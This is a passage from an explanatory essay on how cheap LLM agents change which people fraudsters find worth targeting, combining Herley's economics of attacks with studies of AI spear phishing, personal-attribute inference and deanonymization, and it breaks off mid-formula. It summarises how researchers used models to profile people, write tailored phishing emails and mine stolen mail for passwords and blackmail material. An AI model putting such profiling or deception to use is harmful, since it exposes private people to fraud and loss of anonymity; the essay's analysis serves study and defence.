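# How cheap automated reconnaissance changes which people are worth targeting with manipulation

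## Targeted manipulation and the work of researching a victim

Targeted manipulation is an attempt to deceive or pressure a particular person into acting against their own interest, using information about them. In many online frauds, a message appears to come from a colleague, a recruiter or a bank and mentions real details of the recipient's life. For most of the history of online crime, someone had to find those details by reading about the victim, so criminals had reason to reserve that effort for people with money, access or power and send everyone else the same generic message. Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the reading and writing for cents. If the effort of research used to protect ordinary people from tailored fraud, that protection may be weakening. Whether it is, and for whom, depends on what attackers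 earn as well as what the software can do.

### Manipulation, phishing and profiles

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each family has trouble with some obvious cases. For example, hidden influence describes a forged email well, but not nagging or emotional blackmail, which the victim can see. Joel Rudinow addressed this in 1978 by counting either deception or pressure on a person's weak points as manipulation. Anne Barnhill later added that the influence typically runs against the target's self-interest. Combining the two accounts gives a definition that suits fraud, in which manipulation is deceiving or pressuring a person into acting against their interest. This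 definition covers a fake invoice and a supposed lover who threatens to break off contact unless money arrives, but not an honest argument, even one carefully tailored to the listener.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) draws a different distinction, between harm in the process (someone tries to get around a person's capacity to reason) and harm in the outcome (the person ends up worse off). It holds that manipulation always involves the first and only sometimes the second. That makes sense for Google DeepMind, where the researchers work, because a developer testing a model before release can observe what the model does but not what will later happen to its users. Outcomes matter more in deciding who is worth attacking, since a failed attempt earns the attacker nothing.

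Phishing is manipulation by electronic message, usually to obtain a password, a payment or a way into a computer system. In generic phishing, an attacker sends the same deceptive message to many people. In spear phishing, the attacker writes for one recipient, using information about them. MITRE's *Phishing*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, also applies "spearphishing" to messages aimed at a whole company or industry.

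Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of personalisation in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. At the lowest, the attacker knows nothing in particular about the recipient and might urge them to update software they do not use. At the middle level, the attacker knows where the person works or studies and in what field, which a staff page will often show. At the highest, the message draws on the person's latest projects, specific interests and acquaintances, which take research to find.

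Security professionals call that research reconnaissance, which means gathering information about a person before trying to deceive or manipulate them. Most of it relies on open-source intelligence (OSINT), which is information from public sources such as web pages, directories and social media. The result is a target profile, a summary of one person's work, interests, contacts and circumstances for use in an attack.

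An LLM agent is a large language model that can use tools, such as web search, and take several steps on its own. The agent that Heiding and colleagues built searches, reads the results and searches again until it has enough material, typically after two to five sources, and then writes the profile. A chatbot that only summarises a page it is given is not an agent in this sense, and several early studies of AI and phishing tested only that simpler task.

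### The stages of a targeted attack

Social engineering is security researchers' term for the wider practice of getting people, rather than machines, to give up information or access. The hacker Kevin Mitnick divided such an attack into four phases: research, building trust, exploiting that trust, and using whatever it yields. In *Social Engineering Attack Framework* (2014), Mouton, Malan and colleagues considered this too coarse because it assumed that the attacker already had a goal and a victim, and it left out preparation. With their additions, and with the question of identity treated as a separate step, a fraud by message has seven stages.

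The attacker first chooses a person by deciding what they want and then who could supply it. That person may not be the one who owns what the attacker wants, so someone who owns little may still be the best target. Mouton and colleagues give the example of a security guard who holds information that an intruder needs to get into an organisation.

The attacker then has to find the right person online and confirm the match. Hundreds of people may share a name, and an attacker who merges two people's pages into one profile will write a confident message about a stranger's job. Heiding and colleagues gave profiles of the wrong person the lowest mark on their research scale, and their volunteers had made the search easier by stating an affiliation and a field of work when they signed up. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*,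 started from email addresses, which usually belong to one person. A criminal who has only a name and a town faces a harder task than either team did.

Collecting facts is the third stage. The sources may be company websites, social networks, blogs and forums, or private material such as a bank statement from somebody's rubbish. Mouton and colleagues describe a loop in which the attacker identifies sources, gathers information from them, and repeats the process until the information is relevant and sufficient. According to Amade Nyirak, in *The Attack Cycle*, a guide for security practitioners, attackers spend most of their time and attention on gathering information, because the success of most attacks depends on it. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measurement, but it fits the loop, which can continue for as long as the attacker is willing to keep searching.

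The attacker uses the facts to choose a pretext, an invented situation that gives a reason for making contact. In *Spear-phishing*, Faye Lipson, who investigates scams for the British consumer organisation Which?, describes receiving an email in 2026 from a supposed HR manager at an overseas university, offering a fee for a guest lecture. It described Lipson's field accurately and praised the clarity of the articles. A guest lecture is a good pretext for a journalist with a public record but would be a poor one for a bus driver, and research lets the attacker tell which they are dealing with. Lipson thinks the fraudsters almost certainly used AI both to build the profile and to write the email, though the email alone cannot prove it.

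The fifth stage, writing the message, used to require fluency in the victim's language and some feel for what makes people comply. Standard lists of these influences include authority, scarcity, flattery and a sense of obligation.

Some attacks need only one message and a click, while others involve a conversation in which the attacker builds trust, puts the victim in a suitable emotional state and then makes the request. Mouton and colleagues warn that building rapport "is not trivial and can be time consuming". It can take weeks of friendly messages from a fake dating profile. A careful attacker also leaves the victim feeling good about having helped, so that they do not reflect on what happened.

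In the last step, cashing out, the attacker turns a password, a payment or a piece of access into a gain. Mouton and colleagues exclude this step from the attack proper because using a stolen password no longer involves manipulating anyone. That is reasonable for a study of human weakness, but a study of profit should include cashing out, because a click is worth nothing until someone converts it into money. Much of the experimental literature, including the large trial by Czybik and colleagues, nevertheless measures nothing after the click.

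A generic phisher skips most of this work, since he uses one pretext for everybody and has no identity to confirm or profile to write. The spear phisher used to spend skilled human time on four stages for each new victim: checking the identity, collecting facts, choosing a pretext and writing the message. Conversation, where the fraud needed it, took still more time. Lipson says the profile alone "might once have taken hours" and now takes seconds, though measured times and prices vary more than that. LLM agents directly affect those four stages, and chatbots can plausibly take on much of the conversation. In the last stage, the attacker still has to receive the money and keep it, although a better profile may raise the chance that a victim pays.

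### Automating the research, 2016 to 2023

Attempts to automate this work predate ChatGPT. In 2016 Seymour and Tully, two data scientists at the security company ZeroFOX, demonstrated SNAP_R (Social Network Automated Phishing with Reconnaissance). *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* contrasts the "shotgun approach" of early phishing with narrowly targeted, laborious phishing. SNAP_R was meant to combine the reach of the first with the success rate of the second. It sorted Twitter users by how likely they were to respond and how valuable they looked. For each person it selected, it generated a short message about a topic from their recent posts, added a link, and posted the message at an hour when the person was usually active. Twitter suited this method because its users expected short messages and forgave broken English.

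*Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) reports a success rate of between 30% and 66% in a test on 90 users. The range is wide because automated crawlers also visit links on social media. Seymour and Tully took 30% of the visits to be from human readers because they came through Twitter's own web application. Another 36% came from countries where crawlers were unlikely to operate. The links led only to Google's home page, so the test harmed no one, but it also didn't measure how many of those who clicked would have given up a password.

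The 2018 paper also reports a two-hour race in which the program reached 819 people and a human competitor reached 129. The program got at most 275 clicks and the human at most 49. That is no more than 34% of the program's messages and 38% of the human's, so the program's advantage came entirely from sending more messages. The human used pre-built messages aimed at a particular group of users, so the race did not compare machine research with human research.

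Although SNAP_R made tailored messages easy to produce, Seymour and Tully used it to pursue prominent people. They expected Twitter to close their accounts if they posted indiscriminately, so they favoured a cluster of users with many followers, long histories and profile words such as "CEO".

Language models then removed the need for special expertise. Hazell (2023), in *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write personalized emails for more than 600 British members of Parliament. A short program collected each member's Wikipedia page, GPT-3.5 condensed it into a biography, and the models wrote an email using details such as the member's region, party and interests. Each email cost less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. Hazell, who had no formal background in cybersecurity, completed the main steps in a few hours. The GPT-3.5 sample was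 rather vague, while the GPT-4 sample used details of a politician's career and trade-union family, though Hazell concedes that parts of the emails read as exaggerated or contrived.

Hazell sent none of the emails, so the test produced samples and a cost for generating them, but no success rate. It also began after the hardest research was done. A member of Parliament has a known identity and a Wikipedia page where volunteers have already collected the facts. Most people have neither, so the cost of turning a biography into an email is a poor guide to the cost of finding out who an ordinary person is.

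Both demonstrations used technology that is now outdated. SNAP_R's neural network could write little more than a tweet, and the models Hazell used are several generations old. Agents can now search for information, where Hazell's program used a fixed list of pages, and researchers have sent the resulting messages to real recipients.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Hazell drew an economic conclusion from the price. Following the security researcher Cormac Herley, Hazell reasoned that an attacker who must pay for each additional victim has to be selective, whereas a scalable attack (one whose total cost grows much more slowly than the number of people attacked) can go to almost anyone. Cheap personalisation could therefore make it worthwhile to aim tailored attacks at "a wider segment of users". The step from a few cents per email to a different set of victims contains three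 claims:

1. LLM agents can profile people. Given a name or an address, they find the right person and produce an accurate and useful summary, including for people who are not public figures.

2. Profiling people pays. The extra money that a tailored message brings in exceeds the extra cost of producing it.

3. Attackers therefore choose different people. Those who once received only generic phishing, or nothing, now receive attacks based on research about them.

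Testing the first claim requires checking profiles against the truth and counting how often they describe the wrong person. Hazell's experiment supports only a small part of that claim, that a model can turn an existing biography into a personal message. Accurate profiles would not settle the second claim, because a criminal gains nothing from them if a generic message works as well. Testing it requires sending tailored and generic messages to similar recipients and comparing how much money each kind brings in, as well as how many people click. Data on what happens after the click are scarce.

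Even a profitable technique need not change who gets attacked. Criminals might spend the savings on better research into the same executives, or use cheap profiles to search a large population for the few people worth a human's time, as SNAP_R's selection step did on a small scale. Lipson writes that such attacks "can be launched against anyone", which may well be true, but the target in that case was an investigative journalist with a long public record. Supporting the third claim requires records of actual criminal operations, and figures on victims that show whether tailored attacks have moved toward people who have less money and are less publicly known.

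## The economics of choosing targets

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Cormac Herley, the Microsoft researcher whose reasoning Hazell followed, tried to explain why most people online escape harm. Close to two billion people used the internet by then, and many neglected even basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. Herley looked for the explanation in what attacks cost and earn.

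A criminal who wants money can keep going only if the average attack brings in more than it costs. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, writes this condition as

E{G} − C > 0

where E{G} is the average gain over all attacks, failures included, and C is the average cost. C covers finding suitable victims and turning stolen access into money, as well as the attack itself. It is tempting to treat C as zero when a program does the work. Herley replies that if attacks were really free, criminals would attack everybody continuously, and people would ask why there was so little spam rather than so much.

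### Reach against value

Herley sorts attacks by how their cost grows with the number of people attacked. In a scalable attack, doubling that number far less than doubles the cost. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a 2010 report on Herley's work, a criminal who already has the infrastructure can send ten million phishing emails for hardly more than it costs to send five million. In a targeted attack, the cost is proportional to the number of people, so each new person costs about as much as the last. Herley puts spear phishing in this group because of the research it takes. Florêncio and Herley (2011) note in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

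Herley took a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800, and assumed that it only broke even, meaning it also cost $2,800. For the same amount, an attacker who spent an hour of minimum-wage labour on each person would reach 386 people, or about one for every 900,000 the spammer reached.

A higher success rate cannot by itself make up for attacking so many fewer people. In one experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing fooled 16% of recipients and targeted phishing fooled 72%, which is 4.5 times as many. Total revenue is the number of people attacked, times the success rate, times the average value of a victim, so the targeted attacker also has to take far more money from each victim. If a spammer reaches 10,000 times as many people and the targeted attacker's victims are each worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker still needs to succeed ten times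 as often to earn the same revenue.

Choosing victims raises an attacker's average gain only if value is both concentrated and visible. If everyone had the same amount to steal, or if attackers couldn't tell who had more, they could do no better than pick at random. Wealth and fame meet both conditions, because a few people have a great deal of them and are often easy to identify. But so much concentration leaves very few people above average. Herley puts the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2%, and concludes that a targeted attacker should ignore nearly everyone else. On this account, having too little to justify an attacker's time protects most people more than their passwords do.

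The spam campaign earned only $0.000008 per email, so even cheap personalisation could have lost money. If tailoring had multiplied the campaign's success rate by 4.5, the spammer could still have afforded less than three thousandths of a cent per message for it. An agent that profiles people for five cents each would have cost more than a thousand times that much. Cheap research helps a fraud only if a typical victim is worth much more than a customer for mail-order pills.

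### The value threshold

Herley's condition can be turned into a rule about individuals. Let c be the per-target cost, p the click rate and q the conversion rate (the share of clicks that end in money). If the attacker would take V from a particular person whenever the fraud succeeded, the expected gain from attacking that person is pqV. The attack pays when pqV is greater than c, so the value threshold is

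V* = c/(pq)

If p and q stay fixed, the threshold falls in proportion to the cost. The number of additional people worth attacking then depends on how value is distributed across the population.

As an invented example, suppose the value an attacker could extract from each person follows a Pareto distribution, the standard description of very unequal quantities such as wealth. With a minimum of $10 and an exponent of 1.2, the share of people worth more than V is (10/V)^1.2. Suppose also that pq is 1%, so one attempt in a hundred yields money.

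| Per-target cost | Value threshold | Share of people worth attacking |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $2,000 | 0.17% |
| $5 | $500 | 0.9% |
| $1 | $100 | 6.3% |
| $0.20 | $20 | 44% |
| $0.05 | $5 | 100% |

Cutting the cost of a usable profile from $20 to $1 saves the attacker a lot of money, but about 94% of people are still not worth targeting. Most people become worth targeting as the cost falls from $1 to $0.10. For ordinary people, that drop matters much more than one from $20 to $5.

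The rich remain important even when everybody is worth attacking. In this population, an attacker could take an average of $60 per person, and the top 0.17% hold about 35% of the total. An attacker who spent five cents on each of a million people would expect a profit of about $550,000. About 38% of that would come from the 1,700 or so people who were already worth attacking at a cost of $20 each. Much of the rest would come from the long tail, but the poorest person in it adds only five cents of expected profit. Small changes in costs or success rates would make many of these people unprofitable to attack. The invented population is less unequal than the one Herley had in mind, since about 12% of its members are worth more than the average.

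Two simplifications in the example overstate the benefit of tailoring an attack. The example gives everyone the same chance of falling for the fraud, although rich people may have assistants who screen their email and banks that watch their accounts. It also compares a tailored attack with no attack, when the real alternative is usually a generic message. Tailoring is more profitable than sending a generic message only when V is greater than the extra cost divided by the extra success rate. If a generic message that costs almost nothing succeeds 0.9% of the time and a five-cent tailored one succeeds 1% of the time, the threshold for tailoring is $50 rather than $5, and only about 14% of people are above it. Estimating these quantities takes field data, which Heiding and colleagues have used to calibrate a fuller model of attackers' profits.

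### Telling viable people from the rest

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows what each person is worth. In practice, attackers cannot directly see who would fall for a fraud or whose money they could then move. A viable target has to meet both conditions. Herley (2012) points out in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that being rich does not make someone a viable target. Everyone knows who the hundred richest people are, but attacking them is not a reliable way to make a living.

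Herley treats target selection as a classification problem, like diagnosing a disease. The attacker looks at signs such as a person's postcode, employer or occupation, and attacks if they make success likely enough. Let d be the share of the population that is viable, meaning that an attack on them would succeed, and T the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to profit. When viable people are rare, Bayes' theorem (the rule for updating a probability on new evidence) implies that the signs must be at least T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else.

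If 1 person in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed, T/d is 0.05 divided by 0.0001, or 500. For each viable person, the attacker has to rule out all but about 20 of the 9,999 others without losing the viable one. This is very demanding compared with mammography, which Herley gives as an example. Even after decades of research and millions of examples, a positive mammogram is about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

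An attacker breaks even when the share of attacks that succeed, T, equals the cost of an attack divided by what a success brings in. If the cost falls a hundredfold and the return stays the same, T falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. The signs used to pick targets then need to be only five times as common among viable people as among others, which is much weaker evidence than a mammogram provides. An age bracket or a job title might be enough. At this lower success rate, the attack also reaches far more people who would never have paid.

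This analysis assumes that gathering the signs costs little compared with attacking. That is reasonable when the signs are a postcode and a job title and the attack is weeks of conversation. It fits spear phishing badly, because research was a large part of the cost and an attacker often had to do it before knowing whether the person was worth attacking. If 1 person in 10,000 is viable, as before, and a researcher could recognise that person without error, finding one viable target would cost an average of $200,000 at $20 a profile, or $500 at five cents.

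When observing people was expensive, a target's concentrated value had to be visible before an attacker did any research, as it is for chief executives and members of Parliament. There have always been less obvious people worth defrauding, such as a widow who has just sold a house or a bookkeeper who can approve payments at a small firm, and cheap reconnaissance lets an attacker look for them.

### Why an absurd email can pay

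Herley's 2012 paper takes its title from a well-known advance-fee fraud, in which a stranger offers a share of an African fortune and then asks for payments to release it. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. The story was notorious by then, so it was a very poor choice for a scammer who wanted as many replies as possible.

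Herley argues that the scammer wants replies only from people who are likely to pay. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a long exchange that takes a person's time, so Herley counts the attack as beginning only when the scammer answers a reply. People who write back but later see through the story and send nothing are false positives, and the time spent on them reduces the profit from people who pay. An absurd opening discourages most of them from replying. It is a free classifier, because the recipients who still reply are the most credulous.

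The paper also shows that attacking everyone is profitable only when d, the share of people who are viable, is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attack and G is the net gain from a viable person. If 1% of people are viable, each success has to earn more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise the attacker has to select targets, which leaves many viable people alone. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can rank a viable person above a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success earns nine times the cost of an attempt. The most profitable policy is then to attack 82% of the viable people if 1 person in 10 is viable, but only 34% if 1 in 100 is. By the same formula, if attacks became about eleven times cheaper relative to the gain, the attacker would target 82% of the viable people even when only 1 person in 100 is viable.

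Cost also affects how many failures an attacker can absorb. Herley imagines someone with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries on average. This attacker has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At five cents an attempt, the same budget would pay for 200,000 tries and yield about 200 victims. Herley calls it a Catch-22 that an attacker needs many victims to learn what victims look like, but cannot afford to find them without already knowing. Cheap attempts would let an attacker afford to find enough victims to learn from.

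Herley's paper offers no evidence on which emails make money. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* raises this objection and suggests a more mundane explanation, that most Nigerian emails come from inexperienced scammers who copy a familiar format and mostly fail. This could well be true, and it would undermine Herley's account of why scammers say they are from Nigeria, but the arithmetic of false positives would still apply to any fraud in which answering a reply takes work.

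### The case that AI changes the calculation

Herley's targeted attacker pays for human labour, and several researchers have asked what happens when software does the work instead. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) argued that AI systems would often be cheaper or faster than a person at a task, and that more computing power would let them do the task many more times. This would weaken the trade-off between reaching many people and deceiving each one effectively. Their main example was spear phishing. If software could do some of the research and writing, criminals could spear phish on a mass scale and become "less discriminate in their choice of targets".

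In the same report, Brundage and colleagues also expect attacks to become more finely targeted. Attackers often want only victims with certain properties, such as a high net worth, and software that analyses potential victims makes them easier to find. The researchers think attackers are likely to use large datasets to estimate people's wealth and willingness to pay. The two forecasts are compatible, since some criminals may target more people while others choose their targets more carefully, but together they don't establish whether an ordinary person's risk will rise or fall. When the report appeared, the researchers knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI.

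*Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) argues that human-run scams got plenty of replies but were limited by the slow work of talking each person into sending money. Schneier and Raghavan therefore thought that people testing whether ChatGPT could write a good phishing email were looking at the wrong stage. A language model can conduct the conversation, so one scammer could run hundreds or thousands of them at once, in any language. False positives, in Herley's sense, would then take less of the scammer's time, so the scammer would no longer need an opening that repels sensible people and could try a subtler story on a much larger group. Schneier and Raghavan add that data brokers already sell detailed files on most people, which a model could use to tailor the fraud. Their essay is a forecast without measurements, but it identifies two separate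 kinds of work, research and conversation, that might become cheaper at different times.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) puts the argument in its most general form and tests parts of it. The paper describes a trade-off between reach and effectiveness, in which attackers either go deep against one valuable target or go wide against millions. In its model, the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the fixed cost of developing the attack. Ransomware is a compromise that criminals have had to make. They lock every victim's files and demand payment to unlock them, although many victims would pay more to keep a particular secret, because searching a million computers for a million different secrets was too expensive.

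Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could find passwords in about half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The conventional scan cost $1.50 and the cheapest suitable models cost $60 to $100, so the extra spending paid off only if a password was worth more than about 40 cents. The same comparison of extra cost with extra yield determines whether tailoring a message is worthwhile.

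Carlini and colleagues then had a stronger model read each employee's mail and describe the people the employee wrote to. It correctly identified one man who was having an affair with a colleague, the kind of fact a blackmailer could use. The search cost several thousand dollars for the whole collection, or tens of dollars per employee. They acknowledged that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected prices to keep falling and noted that a model more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 was already better at finding passwords. They argued that errors matter little because a criminal whose attempts fail 10% of the time loses only about 10% of the revenue.

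These experiments begin after a break-in, when the attacker already has private messages, so they do not show that an agent can learn as much from public sources. They also concern getting more from each victim rather than choosing victims. But if software can find the most profitable way to exploit each person, V rises for many people as c falls, and both changes bring more people above the threshold.

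### Limits on the argument

Stealing something is often easier than turning it into money. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so criminals need mules, people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that nobody can recall. According to Herley, a mule can be used once or twice before the transfers start to bounce, and a shortage of mules, not passwords, limited theft from bank accounts. He cites reports that stolen bank credentials sold for fractions of a penny on the dollar. That evidence is more than a decade old, and frauds in which victims send cryptocurrency themselves avoid part of the problem, though someone still has to launder the proceeds.

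If cashing out each success costs m, the threshold becomes m + c/(pq), and no saving on research can bring it below m. In the same invented population, with m at $200, cutting the per-target cost from $20 to five cents raises the share of people worth attacking from 0.15% to 2.7%, which is about 17 times as many people but still a small minority. If the criminal can handle only a fixed number of thefts, say a hundred a month, cheap research may even narrow the choice of victims, because the criminal gains most by targeting the richest viable people the agents can find.

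Competition also reduces the gains. Many criminals can use a technique that costs cents, but a victim's savings can be stolen only once. In the abstract of a talk published by TV Worldwide, Herley says that independent attackers "collide" when they pursue the same people, which lowers each attacker's return. Mass production also lowers the price of what it produces, and Herley notes that each stolen bank login is worth less when the supply grows and mules are scarce. People who receive a well-researched fraudulent message every week may also learn to distrust messages that contain a lot of information about them. If crowding and suspicion together cut pq from 1% to 0.1% in the invented example, the threshold at five cents rises from $5 to $50, and about 86% of people are again not worth targeting. Those people would still have received many messages before criminals learned that targeting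 them was unprofitable.

Defenders can respond too, and they may have the advantage. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models an intruder who must get past n separate defences, each of which fails with probability f. If N attackers try independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − (1 − fⁿ)ᴺ. With ten mediocre defences that each fail 43% of the time, the chance that any of five attackers succeeds is 0.1%. Each further such defence offsets more than a doubling of attacks, so a modest number of extra layers can offset an exponential increase.

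Lohn models intrusions into computer networks, and the result applies poorly to a person at home. That person may have three layers of defence, perhaps a spam filter, their own suspicion and a check by the bank. If each layer fails 43% of the time, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts succeeds is about one in three. The layers are also not fully independent, because somebody who believes the fraudster may ignore the bank's warning. Schneier and Raghavan expect that defence "can and will catch up", though only after a bad period. This is plausible for filters and banks, which protect millions of customers, and less so for individuals who must rely on their own judgement.

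Chatbots may weaken an older defence. Herley suggested flooding criminals with false positives, as hobbyists do when they keep scammers talking for fun. This wastes a human scammer's time, but if a chatbot handles the conversation, each wasted hour costs almost nothing. Decoys would then have to use up something still scarce, such as money mules.

None of these limits protects the rich and powerful. They were already profitable to attack, and cheaper research makes them more profitable, so attacks on ordinary people and on executives could easily increase together. The threshold also doesn't apply to attackers who do not want money, such as a government pursuing a dissident or a stalker pursuing a former partner.

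### What the theory predicts

This theory's more distinctive predictions are about who receives tailored attacks, how much money victims lose to them and how criminals divide their effort. Total fraud losses are a poor test of the theory because they can rise simply when there are more criminals or more people bank online.

1. People with modest savings and little public presence should make up a growing share of those who receive messages based on research about them. If tailored attacks still go almost entirely to executives and officials years after research became cheap, something other than research costs is holding attackers back.

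2. The number of attacks on rich and powerful people should hold steady or rise. Cheaper research gives nobody a reason to give up a profitable target, so a clear fall would suggest that these people had become much harder to defraud, or that criminals with limited capacity had found better prospects elsewhere.

3. The smallest hauls from tailored fraud should shrink as the threshold comes down. If they stay in the hundreds of dollars while the fees charged by mules and money launderers go up, cashing out is setting the floor.

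4. Criminals who can send either kind of message should move from generic to tailored ones. Those who have cheap profiling tools and keep sending the same email to everyone have probably found that tailoring does not earn back even a few cents.

5. Scammers who automate their conversations should open with more believable stories, since extra replies no longer cost them much. If they keep using absurd ones, either Herley's explanation is wrong or a human still has to do expensive work later in the fraud.

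6. The ratio of people profiled to people contacted should reveal how criminals use cheap research. An operation that profiles 100,000 people and writes to the 200 most promising is using agents to find valuable victims, and most people would be no more likely to hear from it than before. If it writes to nearly everyone it profiles, the protection that ordinary people got from being unprofitable has gone.

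## Tests of whether AI agents can profile people

The economic argument depends on an agent being able to produce a correct and useful profile of nearly anyone an attacker picks. Researchers have tested this without sending any messages, by comparing profiles with verifiable facts. Profiling covers three tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. One is collecting published facts, such as a work email address. Another is inferring unstated facts, such as a person's age or income, from what they write. The third is linking an account under an invented name to the real person, which exposes things they wrote only because they expected to stay anonymous.

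Scores from different studies are hard to compare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that every significant paper built its own evaluation on its own private data. A study's higher score may only mean that its subjects were easier to profile.

### Collecting published facts

In 2024, agents could already collect contact details well. In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) gave agents the names of ten leading universities and had them list the computer science professors, then find each one's email address, phone number, office and web page. Human annotators checked the answers against the web. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o found 570 professors and got the email address right for 95.9% of them, the office for 91.2% and the phone number for 71.4%. One built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5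 Sonnet found 612 professors, with broadly similar results, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash refused the task.

Collecting one person's details took an average of 9.1 seconds and cost 2.2 cents, but two features of the test make the agents look better than they are. Kim and colleagues asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if any answer matched, but an attacker would not know which answer was correct. They also measured the cost with a simpler agent that read only search results, and that agent was worse at finding offices and phone numbers than the one that opened web pages. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be only 22 cents. Kim and colleagues did not time people doing the same work.

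The same researchers then looked for the students in 50 of the professors' research groups. The GPT-4o agent listed the students' names almost perfectly but found far fewer contact details than it had for the professors, because many students had published little about themselves. The students were in the same departments as the professors, so the agent's skill does not explain the difference.

Once current AI agents have the right social media page, they make few mistakes in extracting facts from it. In *Social-HUMINT*, Casoria and Romano (2026) ran a group of agents on volunteers' public pages. The agents scored 97.3% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrong facts, and their inferences about unstated facts averaged 4.73 out of 5.

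### Inferring what people did not state

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, carried out the first broad test of whether language models can infer personal attributes from text. In one example, someone complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common. For the main test, the researchers read comments posted between 2012 and early 2016 from 520 Reddit profiles, labelled what they could work out about eight attributes, and compared the models' guesses with those labels. GPT-4's first guess matched the label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its top three guesses matched in 95.2%.

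The labelling took about 112 hours, or 13 minutes per profile, and Staab and colleagues estimated that the model was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than the human labellers. Nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true, so the accuracy figure measures the model's agreement with careful human readers, who could also use search engines and see which forum each comment came from.

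The test also left out any fact those readers could not work out from the comments. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible facts, and the researchers were reasonably sure of only 1,066. GPT-4 was right about most of the facts a patient reader could find, which is a much weaker result than being right about most of the 4,160.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, replaced the single reading with four cooperating agents that gather a user's posts in batches, extract personal details and resolve contradictions. They tested the system on 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. The system produced about 86 details per person, including health conditions and family troubles. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 details and agreed with every one that the system had marked as confident.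 However, they did not know who the users were, so they could only judge whether the posts supported each detail.

The ground truth was firmer for academics and PhD students on Twitter, because they had home pages to check against. GPT-4 got 88% of the inferred details right for the academics and 90% for the students. Profiling a Twitter user cost $0.59 and took about 30 seconds, compared with roughly an hour and 50 times the cost for a human profiler.

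Du and colleagues also used a public set of 300 invented people, for whom the correct answers are known. The table compares GPT-5's results on these people with GPT-4's earlier results on Reddit.

| Attribute | GPT-4, real Reddit users (Staab and colleagues) | GPT-5, invented people (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 95.7% |
| Location | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| Age | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 97.5% |
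| Education | 67.8% | 83.5% |
| Income | 62.5% | 78.9% |

The columns do not measure progress, because the people and the scoring differ. In both of them, though, income comes last.

### Linking an account to a name

Recall and precision measure how well a system links accounts to people. Recall is the share of identifiable people the system names correctly, and precision is the share of its answers that are right. A system can usually raise its precision by answering less often, but this lowers its recall.

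Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the agent a summary of what each user had written. The agent searched the open web and named the right person in 226 cases (67%), the wrong person in 25, and no one in the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes. The researchers estimate that a dedicated human investigator could need hours, but they did not time one.

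They then tried the reverse problem, starting from a known person and looking for that person's account in a fixed collection. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, their system found 45.1% of the matches at 99% precision, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Recall at 90% precision fell only gradually as the collection grew, from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000.

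How much a person had written mattered more. In a separate test on Reddit, the system had to match people's comments in a general film forum with their comments in smaller ones, using only their opinions of films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

In most of these tests, every person had a match to find. A real attacker will often be searching for an account that does not exist. Let π be the share of people who do have a match, t the share of those whom the system matches correctly, and w the share whom it matches to the wrong account. Let f be the share of people without a match for whom it offers one anyway. Lermen and colleagues show that

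precision = πt / (πt + πw + (1 − π)f)

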